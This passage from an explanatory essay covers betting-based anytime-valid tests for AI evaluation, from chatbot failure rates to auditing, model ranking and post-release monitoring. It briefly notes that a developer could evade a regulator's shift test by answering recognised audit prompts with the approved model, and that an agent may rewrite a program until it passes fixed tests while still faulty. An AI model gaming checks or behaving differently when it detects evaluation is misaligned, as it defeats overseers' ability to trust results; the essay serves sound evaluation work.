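- a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the expected score is (1 − p) × 0.999/0.99 + p × 0.1. This equals 1 when p is 1% and falls as p rises, so Skeptic can't expect to profit when the null hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, Skeptic's capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

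Skeptic's capital reaches 20 after 332 passes with no failures. Each failure removes nine tenths of the capital, and Skeptic needs about 254 passes to earn it back. Reaching 20 therefore takes 586 passes if there is one failure and 840 if there are two.

Skeptic could reach the threshold sooner by betting that the chatbot never fails. Each pass then multiplies capital by 1/0.99, and 299 clean trials are enough, as in the fixed test. But a single failure reduces capital to zero, and later passes cannot restore it. The bet on 0.1% takes 33 more trials if there are no failures, but it lets the evaluator continue after a failure. The extra trials seem worthwhile, since even a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

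The calculation also shows that a short test establishes little. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions a common recommendation to test AI products on 10 to 50 varied cases. Such a set may reveal a fault, but 50 clean trials would raise Skeptic's capital to only 1.57, and a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would produce 50 clean trials 60% of the time. Rarer failures need far longer tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this point to work on software reliability in the 1990s. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

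The trials don't have to be independent. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a short proof for bets of this kind, which requires only that the expected failure rate on each trial, given the earlier results, is at least the rate under test. The evaluator can therefore choose the next question based on the last answer. But this makes the conclusion weaker, because rejecting the claim that the risk was at least 1% on every trial shows only that it was lower on some of them. An evaluator can make that true of almost any chatbot by asking easy questions.

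### E-values, e-processes and confidence sequences

Skeptic's capital after exactly 332 trials is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, such as every failure rate from 1% upwards, the bound must hold for each of them. The "e" can stand for "expectation" or "evidence".

An e-process is a running sequence of evidence that is an e-value whenever the test stops. The decision to stop may depend on everything seen so far, but not on future data. Skeptic's capital over the whole test is an e-process. An evaluator can check the results after every trial, stop at trial 20, or ask for a bigger budget at trial 12, and the chance of wrongly clearing the chatbot stays at or below 5%. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

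A separate e-value for each sample size doesn't automatically make an e-process. For example, one ticket might pay 20 if the first 299 trials are clean, and another might pay 20 if there is at most one failure in the first 473. Each has an expected value just below 1 if the chatbot fails 1% of the time. But someone who could swap a losing first ticket for the second would have a 7.6% chance of winning 20, for an expected value of about 1.5. Extending the fixed test makes the same mistake. In a real betting game, someone who lost the first bet would have no money left to buy the second ticket.

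Once capital has reached the target, later losses don't undo the result. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested this in software that certifies the reliability of AI agents, by making an agent succeed until it earned a certificate on its fourteenth task and then fail 340 times in a row. The certificate stood, as the mathematics requires, because the 5% limit covers the chance of ever issuing one wrongly. Anyone who saw those 340 failures should still stop using the agent, because the certificate only concerns its behaviour up to the fourteenth task, and an agent can change.

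A confidence sequence gives a range of plausible failure rates instead of testing a single rate. Skeptic plays a separate game against every candidate rate, and the range consists of the rates against which capital has not reached 20. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), which concerns robots, finds this range by checking a fine grid of candidates and then refining the edges. With bets based on a 0.1% failure rate, 1,000 trials without a failure rule out every rate above 0.40%. If one early trial had failed, the limit would be 0.57%. An ordinary 95% confidence limit for 1,000 clean trials is tighter, at 0.30%, but it is valid only if the evaluator had planned on exactly 1,000. The chance that a confidence sequence ever excludes the true rate during the test is at most 5%.

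### Choosing the bets

Any sequence of fair bets gives a valid test, even one that never stakes anything, but a good sequence makes money quickly when the null hypothesis is false. As with forecasts, the usual aim is to maximise the expected logarithm of capital, following Kelly. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.1%, betting on that rate adds an average of 0.0067 to the logarithm per trial, the highest average of any bet. The test's approximate length is the logarithm of the target divided by this growth rate, so reaching a target of 20 takes about 445 trials on average. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) makes this rule precise.

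A bet on the wrong failure rate can fail even when the null hypothesis is false. Suppose the chatbot fails 0.5% of the time, which is well below 1%. The bet on 0.1% then loses too much on each failure, and capital tends towards zero. Capital still has about a 51% chance of ever reaching 20, because of lucky runs early on. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the term "indifference rate" for the failure rate above which capital tends towards zero. For this bet it is 0.39%.

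Skeptic can reduce the danger by splitting the capital between several rival rates. If half goes on 0.1% and half on 0.5%, the total is always at least half of what the better bet would have earned with all the money.

| Rate Skeptic bets on | Clean trials to reach 20 | Passes needed with one failure | Indifference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | Can't recover | 0% |
| 0.1% | 332 | 586 | 0.39% |
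| Half on 0.1%, half on 0.5% | 387 | 625 | 0.72% |
| 0.5% | 595 | 733 | 0.72% |

The split bet takes 55 more clean trials than the bet on 0.1% alone, but it will eventually clear any chatbot with a failure rate below 0.72%. Skeptic could also spread the money evenly over all rates from 0 to 1%, which takes 449 clean trials. The weights are a way of hedging and needn't match anyone's beliefs. The 5% limit holds even if Skeptic chooses them badly.

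Skeptic can also learn the rival rate as the data arrive. For example, Skeptic could start at 0.1% and treat that guess as one failure in 1,000 earlier trials. The rate for the next bet would then be 1/1,500, or 0.067%, after 500 trials with no failures, and 2/1,500, or 0.133%, after 500 trials with one failure. Skeptic can use any estimate that depends only on past trials. Early bets will be poor if the data are not yet informative, and money lost on them is not refunded.

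### Null hypotheses with many members

In the chatbot test, 1% is the hardest rate in the null hypothesis for Skeptic to beat, so a bet that is fair at 1% gives Skeptic no expected profit at the other rates either. Often there is no obvious hardest case. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a new chatbot fails less often than the old one, without knowing either rate. The null hypothesis then includes every pair of rates in which the new chatbot is no better. Skeptic can play a separate game against each pair, using the same data, and report the lowest capital. If the lowest capital is 20, the data make every pair implausible.

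A general method called universal inference does this with likelihoods. It divides the probability that Skeptic's bets gave to the data by the highest probability that any member of the null hypothesis gives to the same data. Choosing the member most favourable to the null hypothesis after seeing the results can only lower the ratio, so the ratio is safe but may be lower than necessary. Chugg and colleagues note that when Skeptic has one specific alternative in mind, there is always a log-optimal e-value that is at least as large for every possible outcome. But recalculating it after each observation generally doesn't produce an e-process, so an evaluator may have to finish a planned batch of trials before looking at the results, and multiply the e-values of successive batches.

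Some claims cover so many possibilities that likelihoods are inconvenient or don't exist. Suppose graders score each answer for harm from 0 to 1, and the null hypothesis is that the average is at least 0.01. For an answer with score x, Skeptic can multiply capital by 1 + k(0.01 − x), where k is the size of the bet. With k at 10/11, a harmless answer multiplies capital by 1.009 and a completely harmful one by 0.1, as before. A score of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.55. The expected factor is at most 1 for every distribution of scores with an average of 0.01 or more, so the evaluator needn't know anything else about the distribution.

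For a few very broad null hypotheses, no single game lets Skeptic profit. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Skeptic can still test it by playing many games in parallel and reporting the worst result, or by ignoring some of the data.

### P-values, Bayes factors and Wald's test

The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so capital of 20 gives a p-value of 5%. The reciprocal of a p-value is not a valid e-value, because its expected value is too high. One safe conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 5% into an e-value of only 2.2. Such conversions usually lose evidence, so it is better to design the bets for the problem.

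P-values and e-values can also diverge as a study grows. In Patra and Jha's reading-app example, a trial with 100 pupils per group finds a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, and one with 10,000 per group finds a gain of 0.03. Both results have a p-value of 3.4%. An e-value built from bets spread over a wide range of effects is 2.2 for the small trial and 0.27 for the large one, because a gain of 0.03 poorly supports most of those effects.

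E-values also let an evaluator change the error limit after seeing the result. If the evaluator plans to use a 5% limit and Skeptic's capital turns out to be 100, the evaluator can report a rejection at 1%. The error guarantee still holds on average, though it would not with ordinary p-values, because stricter claims based on e-values must be correspondingly rarer when the null hypothesis is true.

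Bayes factors are e-values when the null hypothesis is a single set of probabilities. When the null contains several sets, a Bayes factor averages over them and, as Polson and colleagues stress, is a fair bet only against that average. This can matter a lot in the chatbot test. Suppose a Bayesian compares a 0.1% failure rate with a null hypothesis that treats every rate from 1% to 100% as equally likely. The Bayes factor reaches 20 after 17 trials without a failure, but a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would pass all 17 trials 84% of the time.

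The Bayesian reasoning here is valid. Someone who believed that an unsafe chatbot was as likely to fail half the time as 1% of the time should treat 17 clean trials as strong evidence of safety. But an evaluator who has promised not to clear any chatbot that fails 1% of the time with more than 5% probability can't rely on that belief. A Bayesian who instead put all the weight of the null hypothesis on a 1% failure rate would get the same number as Skeptic.

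Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, uses the same likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 1% but has two boundaries. The evaluator clears the chatbot at the upper boundary and stops without clearing it at the lower one. If the error limits are 5% for clearing a chatbot with a 1% failure rate and 10% for failing to clear one with a 0.1% rate, Wald's usual approximations put the boundaries at 18 and 0.105. A failure in any of the first six trials would then end the test. The test is very efficient if one of the two rates is correct and the evaluator stops at whichever boundary is reached first. An e-process has no lower boundary, so the evaluator may continue after bad luck, but must reach 20 instead of 18 to clear the chatbot.

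In this test, capital as low as 1/20 is strong evidence against a failure rate of 0.1% or less, because its reciprocal, 20, is an e-value for that claim. But it doesn't show that the rate is at least 1%, because the rate could easily be 0.5%.

### What the freedom to stop costs

The main objection to e-values is that they have less power, meaning a lower chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis, than a well-planned fixed test of the same size. With a limit of 299 trials, the bet on 0.1% has no power because its capital can't exceed 15, which is below the threshold for rejection. The fixed test passes a chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate 74% of the time. With a limit of 473 trials, the bet passes that chatbot 72% of the time, compared with 92% for the fixed test that tolerates one failure.

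Other comparisons also favour the fixed test. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with 100 observations in which a standard fixed test has 91% power. Betting on the likelihood ratio has 79% power if Skeptic knows the true effect in advance, and 47% if Skeptic must learn it from the data. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report 90% power for a fixed test and 44% for an e-process. They estimate that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match the fixed test's power.

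Defenders of sequential tests reply that these comparisons evaluate the sequential test only at the time for which the fixed test was designed. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) points out that the fixed test has its power only at that planned time, while the sequential test can be used at any time. If the evaluator can keep collecting data, the sequential test's power over its whole run is typically 100%. *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) mentions that statisticians sometimes call such tests "tests of power 1" for this reason.

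A sequential test may need fewer trials on average than a fixed test. When a chatbot has a 0.1% failure rate, the bet on 0.1% clears it at trial 332 in 72% of cases and by trial 587 in 90%. The average is 445 trials, compared with 473 for the fixed test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) finds the same pattern in a larger experiment. At the planned sample of 2,676, the sequential test has 73% power and the fixed test has 95%, but the sequential test needs fewer observations on average when the experimenter can stop early or continue past the planned sample. The lower average does not help an evaluator who can run only 299 trials.

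Koning and van Meer show how that evaluator can make any fixed test anytime-valid without losing power at the planned end. After each observation, the evaluator calculates the probability that the fixed test will eventually reject if the null hypothesis is true. For the 299-trial test, this probability starts just under 5%, rises to 37% after 200 clean trials, and drops to zero at the first failure. Up to a constant factor, it equals Skeptic's capital from the bet on no failures. The drawback is that this bet is all-or-nothing, so the evaluator has no capital left to continue with after a failure.

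Holmes and Walker use the same probability to stop early. They reject the null hypothesis once it passes a high threshold, and make the final test slightly stricter to compensate. In their examples, this reduces the sample by 20 to 25% when the null hypothesis is false and lowers power by about half a percentage point. On data from a stroke trial with 19,397 patients, the method would have reached the original conclusion after 7 months instead of 15. The method requires a maximum sample size fixed in advance, and it can't shorten the 299-trial test, since no valid test can.

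Another complaint is that the evidence depends on the bettor. After the same 332 clean trials, an evaluator who had bet on 0.1% would report capital of 20, and one who had bet on 0.5% would report 5.3. Chugg and colleagues accept this but reply that analysts also choose between different p-values and different Bayesian priors. That is fair, although some simple problems have a single best p-value that doesn't depend on the size of the effect, and e-values have no equivalent. Mixing over alternatives makes the choice less important, but the evaluator should still publish the betting rule before the first trial.

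Critics also consider it too demanding to require capital of 1/α for an error limit of α. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process with a target of 20 raised false alarms in 2.2% of studies, compared with the permitted 5%. They explain that the limit covers endless monitoring, whereas their studies ended at 1,000 pupils per group. They also checked the capital only after every 10 pupils, so it could pass 20 and fall back unnoticed, and their bets covered many effects that didn't occur.

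The chatbot test has little slack of this kind if it can run indefinitely. Capital rises by less than 1% per pass, so it can't overshoot the target by much, and for a chatbot that fails 1% of trials, the chance that capital eventually reaches 20 is between 4.95% and 5%. The slack appears when the number of trials is limited. If testing must end at trial 332, the error rate is only 3.6%. Ramdas and Wang note that an evaluator who knows how the e-value behaves under the null hypothesis can use a lower threshold. If testing must end at trial 299, a threshold of 14.9 is enough, but a chatbot can reach it only by passing all 299 trials, so the test is the same as the fixed one.

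## Anytime-valid tests tried on AI systems

Researchers have begun trying these tests on language models and image classifiers. Most studies replay recorded or simulated answers, so the researchers, unlike someone evaluating a new chatbot, can repeat an evaluation many times and compare each verdict with the truth.

### Searching for a weak spot

The chatbot test concerned one overall failure rate. But a system that is reliable on average can be unreliable on certain topics, and auditors usually search for such weaknesses by using each result to decide what to try next. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues turn this search into a betting test. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs on which the system's average score falls below a chosen threshold. They also require the group to make up at least 5% of all inputs.

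The test has two null hypotheses:

- **The model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has good evidence of one.
- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that this auditor will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases, and will test only failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system passes this particular audit.

These hypotheses can't both be true, because nobody can find a failure mode that doesn't exist. An auditor can therefore test each of them at the 5% level and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true one. But both are false if a failure mode exists and the auditor never finds it.

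The auditor bets against the model's null hypothesis by picking a group of inputs on which the system seems to perform poorly and drawing a case from it. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor suspects that the system gets only 60% of the group right. A wrong answer then multiplies capital by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the suspicion is correct, capital reaches 20 after about 19 cases on average.

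Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes built from such bets.

| E-process | Accuracy the auditor bets on | When the betting starts |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Fixed in advance | At the first case |
| LR-UI | Learned from earlier results | At the first case |
| SR-LR | Fixed in advance | Capital split among many starting points |
| SR-LR-UI | Learned from earlier results | Capital split among many starting points |

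Auditors who need time to find the weak spot lose money while they search, and splitting the capital limits that loss. Suppose the first 30 cases come from a part of the system that works well, with 27 right answers and three wrong ones. The bet on 60% then leaves capital of only 0.0016, which would have to grow almost 13,000-fold to reach 20. If the auditor had divided the capital evenly among 100 accounts that start betting one after another, the account that starts at case 31 would have 0.01 and would need to grow 2,000-fold.

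The first experiment simulated an AI system's answers to the 448 questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice problems in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers set the probability of a right answer for each subject and level of difficulty, then drew right and wrong answers at random. In the version with the largest fault, the simulated system got 25% to 40% of chemistry questions right and at least 85% of the others. An automated auditor, which wasn't given the subjects, could check up to 250 answers and had to learn from the wording of the questions where mistakes were likely.

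The researchers ran each version 100 times. Among the tests that used the adaptive auditor, SR-LR-UI detected faults most often. Sampling plans fixed in advance, such as spreading the questions evenly over known groups, did much worse. An auditor who already knew the fault needed only about 15 to 25 answers, which fits the worked example above, but this is a best case because such an auditor hardly needs to search. None of the tests reported a fault when the system had none. A test with no false alarms in 100 runs could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is within the 5% limit.

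The second experiment used real output from a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes at an urban medical centre. The information falls into 28 categories, such as housing, drug use and safety from abuse. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model's output matched the experts' annotations 88% of the time, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. It was lowest for whether a patient was a high priority, for instance because they were homeless and ready to leave hospital.

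With the accuracy threshold set at 83%, 11 of the 28 categories fell below it. A single category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, too little to count as a failure mode, but the two worst together make up 7.1% and average 63% accuracy. The adaptive auditor learned to sample weak categories more often, and the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84. Over 40 repetitions, SR-LR-UI again did best among the tests that were not given the weak categories in advance.

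This is better evidence that the method can find real weaknesses than the simulated experiment was. But the model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the annotators. With 81 notes per category, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a category such as mental health, at 79%, could have fallen below 83% by chance, though chance is not a plausible explanation for a score of 58%.

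### Why an audit can't certify a pass early

An auditor can report a failure mode as soon as capital reaches 20, but must wait until the budget of m cases runs out to report a pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before then, no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can have more power than its error rate.

To see why, suppose the budget is 40 cases. In one audit, the system is sound and the auditor never finds a fault. In another, the auditor tests the same healthy groups for 39 cases, then finds a failing group at case 40. The two audits produce the same kind of data through case 39, so a test with a 30% chance of passing the sound system by then has the same chance of passing the faulty one. If the test may wrongly pass a faulty system at most 5% of the time, it can pass the sound one by case 39 at most 5% of the time too. An evaluator could do equally well by ignoring the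 data and passing one system in 20 at random.

Betting against the auditor's null hypothesis therefore starts at case 40. If the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 95%, each right answer multiplies capital by 1.12 and each wrong one divides it by 3. Even with no wrong answers, the system needs 27 right ones to pass, so it can't pass before case 66. The budget determines how hard the auditor must look before giving up. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting it to the number of attempts a typical user might make, or higher when failures would be serious. In their simulations, budgets of 10, 40 and 70 gave similar results.

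Even after the budget is spent, a pass, which means rejecting the auditor's null hypothesis, shows only that the auditor tested at least one group, from case 40 onwards, on which the system met the threshold. A weak auditor who picked comparisons from the clinical notes at random would see 88% agreement. By betting on 88%, they could expect to pass the model after about 310 comparisons, despite its 11 weak categories. In the GPQA experiment, the fixed sampling plans often passed faulty systems. The researchers call such passes mathematically correct but warn that people may mistake them for evidence that the system is robust.

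A pass would mean much more if the auditor were certain to converge on a failing group whenever one exists. For such auditors, Zhou and colleagues prove that the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, so rejecting one amounts to accepting the other. Many ordinary search methods have this property in the long run. But the theorem doesn't specify a sufficient budget, so an evaluator with 40 cases can't rely on it.

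The definition of a failure mode also leaves out rare dangers. If one prompt in a million makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, those prompts are far too small a group to count. Auditors could lower the minimum share, but then they would need a much better search to find the group. Auditors who write their own test prompts, as is usual when trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, rarely know how common such prompts are among real users, so their conclusions apply only to the mix of prompts they write.

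### Measuring accuracy with fewer questions

Before a release, developers often want to know a model's accuracy on a large set of questions without running all of them. Earlier models have usually answered the same questions, and their results show which ones are easy. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses these results to predict the new model's answers, then uses the predictions to choose questions and place bets. The evaluator stops once the confidence sequence for the model's accuracy is narrow enough.

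The method can tolerate bad predictions because it uses each answer to correct them. Suppose the predictions for 500 questions average 70%, and the evaluator picks a question at random whose prediction turns out to be 90%. If the model answers correctly, the estimate of overall accuracy from this question is 0.7 + (1 − 0.9) = 0.8. If the model gets it wrong, the estimate is 0.7 + (0 − 0.9) = −0.2. A single estimate can be impossible, as this negative accuracy is, but the average over all questions and answers equals the true accuracy even if the predictions are poor.

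Choosing the questions unevenly makes the estimates vary more. If the evaluator picks one question only a tenth as often as the average, the correction for that question has to count ten times as much. A wrong answer would then give an estimate of 0.7 − 9 = −8.3. Skeptic must keep every bet small enough to survive such an estimate, so capital grows slowly even when one never occurs.

This helps explain why elaborate ways of choosing questions often gained nothing. Hsu and Shekhar simulated five kinds of new model, four of them from past results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. No rule for choosing questions was best in all five cases, and random choice was competitive in each when paired with the simpler of two kinds of bet. The predictions helped less when the new model differed from its predecessors, as in one case where the earlier models averaged 26% and the new one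 scored 94%. Past results may therefore help an evaluator least when a new model is a large advance.

The error guarantee also may not hold in practice. In theory, Skeptic plays against every possible accuracy, but the program checks only a few hundred and reports the range from the lowest value not rejected to the highest. Hsu and Shekhar say that this does not in general give a valid confidence sequence. In their simulations, the range contained the true accuracy about as often as it should, but they ran each setting at most 50 times, too few to detect a small excess of errors.

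Evaluators can save far more by deciding in advance what they want to know. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares two ways of finding out which of two models is more accurate. It uses records of how 15 models answered the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, with each question asked in 100 different wordings. Hait took the top two models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct (79.7% on average across subjects) and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (69.9%), and simulated an evaluator who asked both the same questions.

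In the pooled design, the evaluator draws questions from the target mix of subjects and keeps one confidence sequence for the average difference between the models. In the stratified design, the evaluator keeps a separate confidence sequence for each of the 57 subjects and combines them. The table gives the median number of questions the evaluator needed to identify the better model. The stratified figures use the best stratified plan for each mix.

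| Mix of subjects | Stratified | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects count equally | 30,385 | 305 |
| Subjects count by number of questions | 23,985 | 305 |
| Science and mathematics count double | 27,585 | 305 |

The pooled design needed about 99% fewer questions in every case. Most of this reduction follows from arithmetic. Dividing the questions among 57 subjects leaves each with 1/57 of the data, so the evaluator needs 57 times as many questions to make each subject's range as narrow as the pooled one. The 5% error limit must also cover all 57 ranges at once, which widens each one.

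Hait calls the stratified design intentionally conservative and mentions a sharper method that also samples by subject but tests only the overall average. The replay doesn't include that method, so the 99% doesn't measure the saving over the best alternative. The stratified design also establishes more than the pooled test, which can't show where Llama's lead was small. That lead ranged from 0.3 to 31.6 percentage points across subjects. An evaluator worried about one dangerous subject has to test that subject separately.

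The pooled test was within a factor of two of the theoretical optimum. A version that checked the results more often and tested only whether Llama was better used a median of 205 questions when all subjects counted equally. Hait calculates that any valid test certain to eventually identify Llama as better must use at least 117 questions on average.

Hait also simulated an evaluator who compares two equally good models and keeps checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval. The evaluator wrongly declared the first model better in 16.4% of 10,000 simulations, compared with an expected 2.5% for a single planned check. A conservative anytime-valid method made no such mistakes in 10,000 simulations. However, being able to stop at any time required many more questions. In a simulation where the models differed by 7.3 percentage points, the pooled test took a median of 965 questions. A planned test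 would have had an even chance of detecting the difference with 176 questions, but only if the evaluator knew the variances and which model to expect to win.

### Ranking models by people's preferences

Many tasks have no single right answer, so leaderboard operators often show people two anonymous answers and ask which they prefer. Votes keep arriving, and operators can check the ranking at any time. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SERPANT for this setting, which runs betting tests on pairs of models and limits the chance of making even one false claim about any pair.

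That limit is harder to meet as models are added. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the simplest way to keep the overall error rate at 5% is to require capital of 900 for each pair instead of 20, which takes a little over twice as many votes per pair. SERPANT reduces the number of votes needed by choosing comparisons as in a tournament, so that most votes go to the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. It produces a partial ranking, which can leave two models unordered when the evidence is too weak.

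Google researchers Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) went further and produced complete rankings in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*. They keep two amounts of capital for each pair of models, one for each model that might be better. With a bet that people prefer model B 60% of the time, a vote for B multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a vote for A multiplies it by 0.8. If 60% is correct, the capital reaches 20 after about 150 votes on average. A bet on the correct rate takes only about 25 votes when that rate is 75%, but about 600 when it is 55%.

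Once one of the capitals reaches its target, a sorting algorithm accepts the winner and chooses the next pair. The researchers also vary the error limit from pair to pair, raising it where votes are slow to settle the winner or where a mistake would hardly affect the ranking, such as between two models that people like almost equally.

They replayed recorded preferences from three datasets, each covering 17 to 46 models. The method used about 7% to 22% of the available votes, and its rankings were almost as good as a standard ranking based on all of them. In the largest dataset, it used 9.7% of the votes. Its two versions agreed with 60.1% and 61.0% of people's preferences there, compared with 62.6% for the standard ranking and 50% for a random order. No ranking could agree with all the votes, partly because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

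Much of this saving comes from sorting rather than betting. The 46 models form 1,035 pairs, but one of the sorting algorithms never needs more than 213 comparisons, so it skips about four fifths of the pairs. The researchers also had a language model choose prompts on which people were likely to have a clear preference. This helped only a little, as the chosen prompts needed fewer votes than random ones in 57% to 59% of trials. The researchers did not compare their method with fitting the standard ranking to a random tenth of the votes, which might have worked nearly as well.

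The error rates were also higher than one would expect, given that the standard version of the ranking experiment used a 5% error limit for each comparison. With prompts chosen by the language model, the test picked the right winner in 97.5% of comparisons on one dataset, but only 91.7% and 85.7% on the others. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the lowest figure to a shortage of data, since every pair in that dataset had fewer than 100 votes. Establishing a 60% preference usually takes more votes than that. If the votes run out before capital reaches 20 and a winner is named anyway, the 5% limit doesn't apply to that result. A real leaderboard would have to collect more votes or leave the pair unranked.

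Leaderboards have become a popular use of anytime-valid tests. Papers from late 2026 include *Rank Confidence Sequences*, *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, and *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, which is about finding the top few models.

### Watching a model after release

Developers may update a model after it passes an evaluation, and further training can make it less safe even when the training data are harmless. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) imagine a regulator who approves a model, later hears that its behaviour may have changed, and poses as a customer to check. The null hypothesis is that the model's behaviour has not changed since the regulator approved it.

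The regulator gives each prompt to both the approved model and the current one, and a separate program scores the two outputs for some behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. A small neural network then converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. Capital is multiplied by

1 + (number for the approved model) − (number for the current model).

If the models behave alike, the two numbers have the same average, so the bet is fair. After each batch of prompts, the network learns from the results which scores distinguish the models, but each bet uses only new data.

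Suppose the network has learned to score harmless outputs 0.4 and toxic ones −0.4. If only the current model's output is toxic, capital grows by a factor of 1.8, and if only the approved model's output is toxic, it falls to a fifth of its previous value. Capital stays the same if both outputs are harmless or both are toxic. If the share of toxic outputs has risen from 2% to 10%, capital reaches 20 after roughly 115 prompts on average.

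The regulator may not care about very small changes, so Richter and colleagues add a tolerance, ε. They divide capital by e^ε after every prompt, which prevents Skeptic from profiting on average unless the models differ by more than ε. In the example, a tolerance of 0.02 raises the average number of prompts from about 115 to about 380.

Rare behaviour takes much longer to detect. If the approved model never produces toxic outputs and the current one does so once in 1,000 prompts, the same bet needs six toxic outputs to reach 20, which takes about 6,000 prompts. By then the model may have given other users many more toxic outputs.

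Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model further to remove its safety training and saved ten altered versions of it. They compared these with the originals on prompts designed to elicit toxic text. With up to 2,000 samples per run, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the version of Llama closest to the original, and it detected larger changes sooner. They report that their experiments confirmed the theoretical guarantees, including the limit on false alarms.

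This is a realistic danger, because anyone who can download an open model can remove its safety training in the same way. Without a tolerance, the test responds to any change in the scores, even an improvement, so an alarm should lead to a full evaluation rather than directly to a penalty. The regulator also needs the approved model's outputs for comparison. A company that recognised the regulator's prompts could evade the test by secretly answering them with the approved version.

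AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and can go wrong during a run. Developers therefore use verifiers, programs that score an agent's work, to decide whether a run should continue. In December 2025, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues applied sequential tests to such verifiers in E-valuator.

A simple test of this kind could use the null hypothesis that the run will succeed. Suppose a verifier has flagged 10% of the steps in past successful runs and 30% of the steps in failed ones. Each flag multiplies capital by 3, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.78. Three flags at the start of a run bring capital to 27, which is enough to stop the run. If every step of a successful run has a 10% chance of being flagged, regardless of what came before, the test will stop at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

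That assumption can easily fail when agents get new kinds of work. If harder tasks raise the flag rate in successful runs to 15%, the expected capital after 20 steps is about 8 instead of 1, and the 5% limit no longer holds. Developers would need new examples of successful runs on the harder tasks to set the bets correctly.

Deciding whether to release an agent's answer requires the opposite null hypothesis, that the answer is wrong. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, the agent keeps revising its answer until a checker approves it. To bet fairly in this setting, the developer must know how the checker scores wrong answers that have been through the same revisions. For example, an agent that rewrites a program until it passes a fixed set of tests may end up with a faulty program that passes them all. If the developer set the bets using only wrong first attempts, which the checker catches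 more easily, the capital would overstate the evidence that the answer is right.

### Guarantees, savings and safety outcomes

The studies differ in what they measured and in how well they could check their error limits.

| Study | Outcome measured | Data needed | Evidence on the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, GPQA | Simulated accuracy | 15–25 answers if the auditor knows the fault | No false alarms in 100 runs |
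| Zhou and colleagues, clinical notes | Agreement with experts | Up to 400 comparisons | None, since the model had real weaknesses |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Simulated accuracy | Varies, with no rule best throughout | No general guarantee for the program used |
| Hait | Recorded accuracy | 305 questions instead of 23,985 or more | No false positives in 10,000 simulations of a conservative version |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Recorded preferences | About 7–22% of the votes | Wrong winner in 2.5–14.3% of comparisons |
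| Richter and colleagues | Toxicity | Up to 2,000 samples | Confirmed, according to the researchers |

The two doubtful entries in the last column don't contradict Ville's inequality. In one case the program skips most of the candidates the theorem covers, and in the other the recorded votes probably ran out too soon. Evaluators with limited time and money are likely to take the same shortcuts, so they should report whether a test reached its target or ran out of data.

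The savings are hard to compare because the studies used different baselines. Hait's 99% is measured against a design that also gives results for every subject, and the ranking study's 78% to 93% is measured against using every vote. Neither figure shows that a betting test needs less data than a well-planned fixed test, and Hait's simulation with a difference of 7.3 points suggests that a betting test can need several times more.

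Toxicity is the only outcome in the table that developers commonly treat as a safety problem in its own right. Errors in clinical notes could harm patients, but that experiment measured only agreement with annotators. None of these studies tested whether a model helps people build weapons or tries to escape oversight. The audits also used comparatively lenient standards, accepting errors in 15% to 17% of cases. If an auditor accepted only a 1% error rate, a system would need at least 299 flawless trials, the same number as the chatbot, all after the search budget ran out.

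## From test results to the probability of a catastrophe

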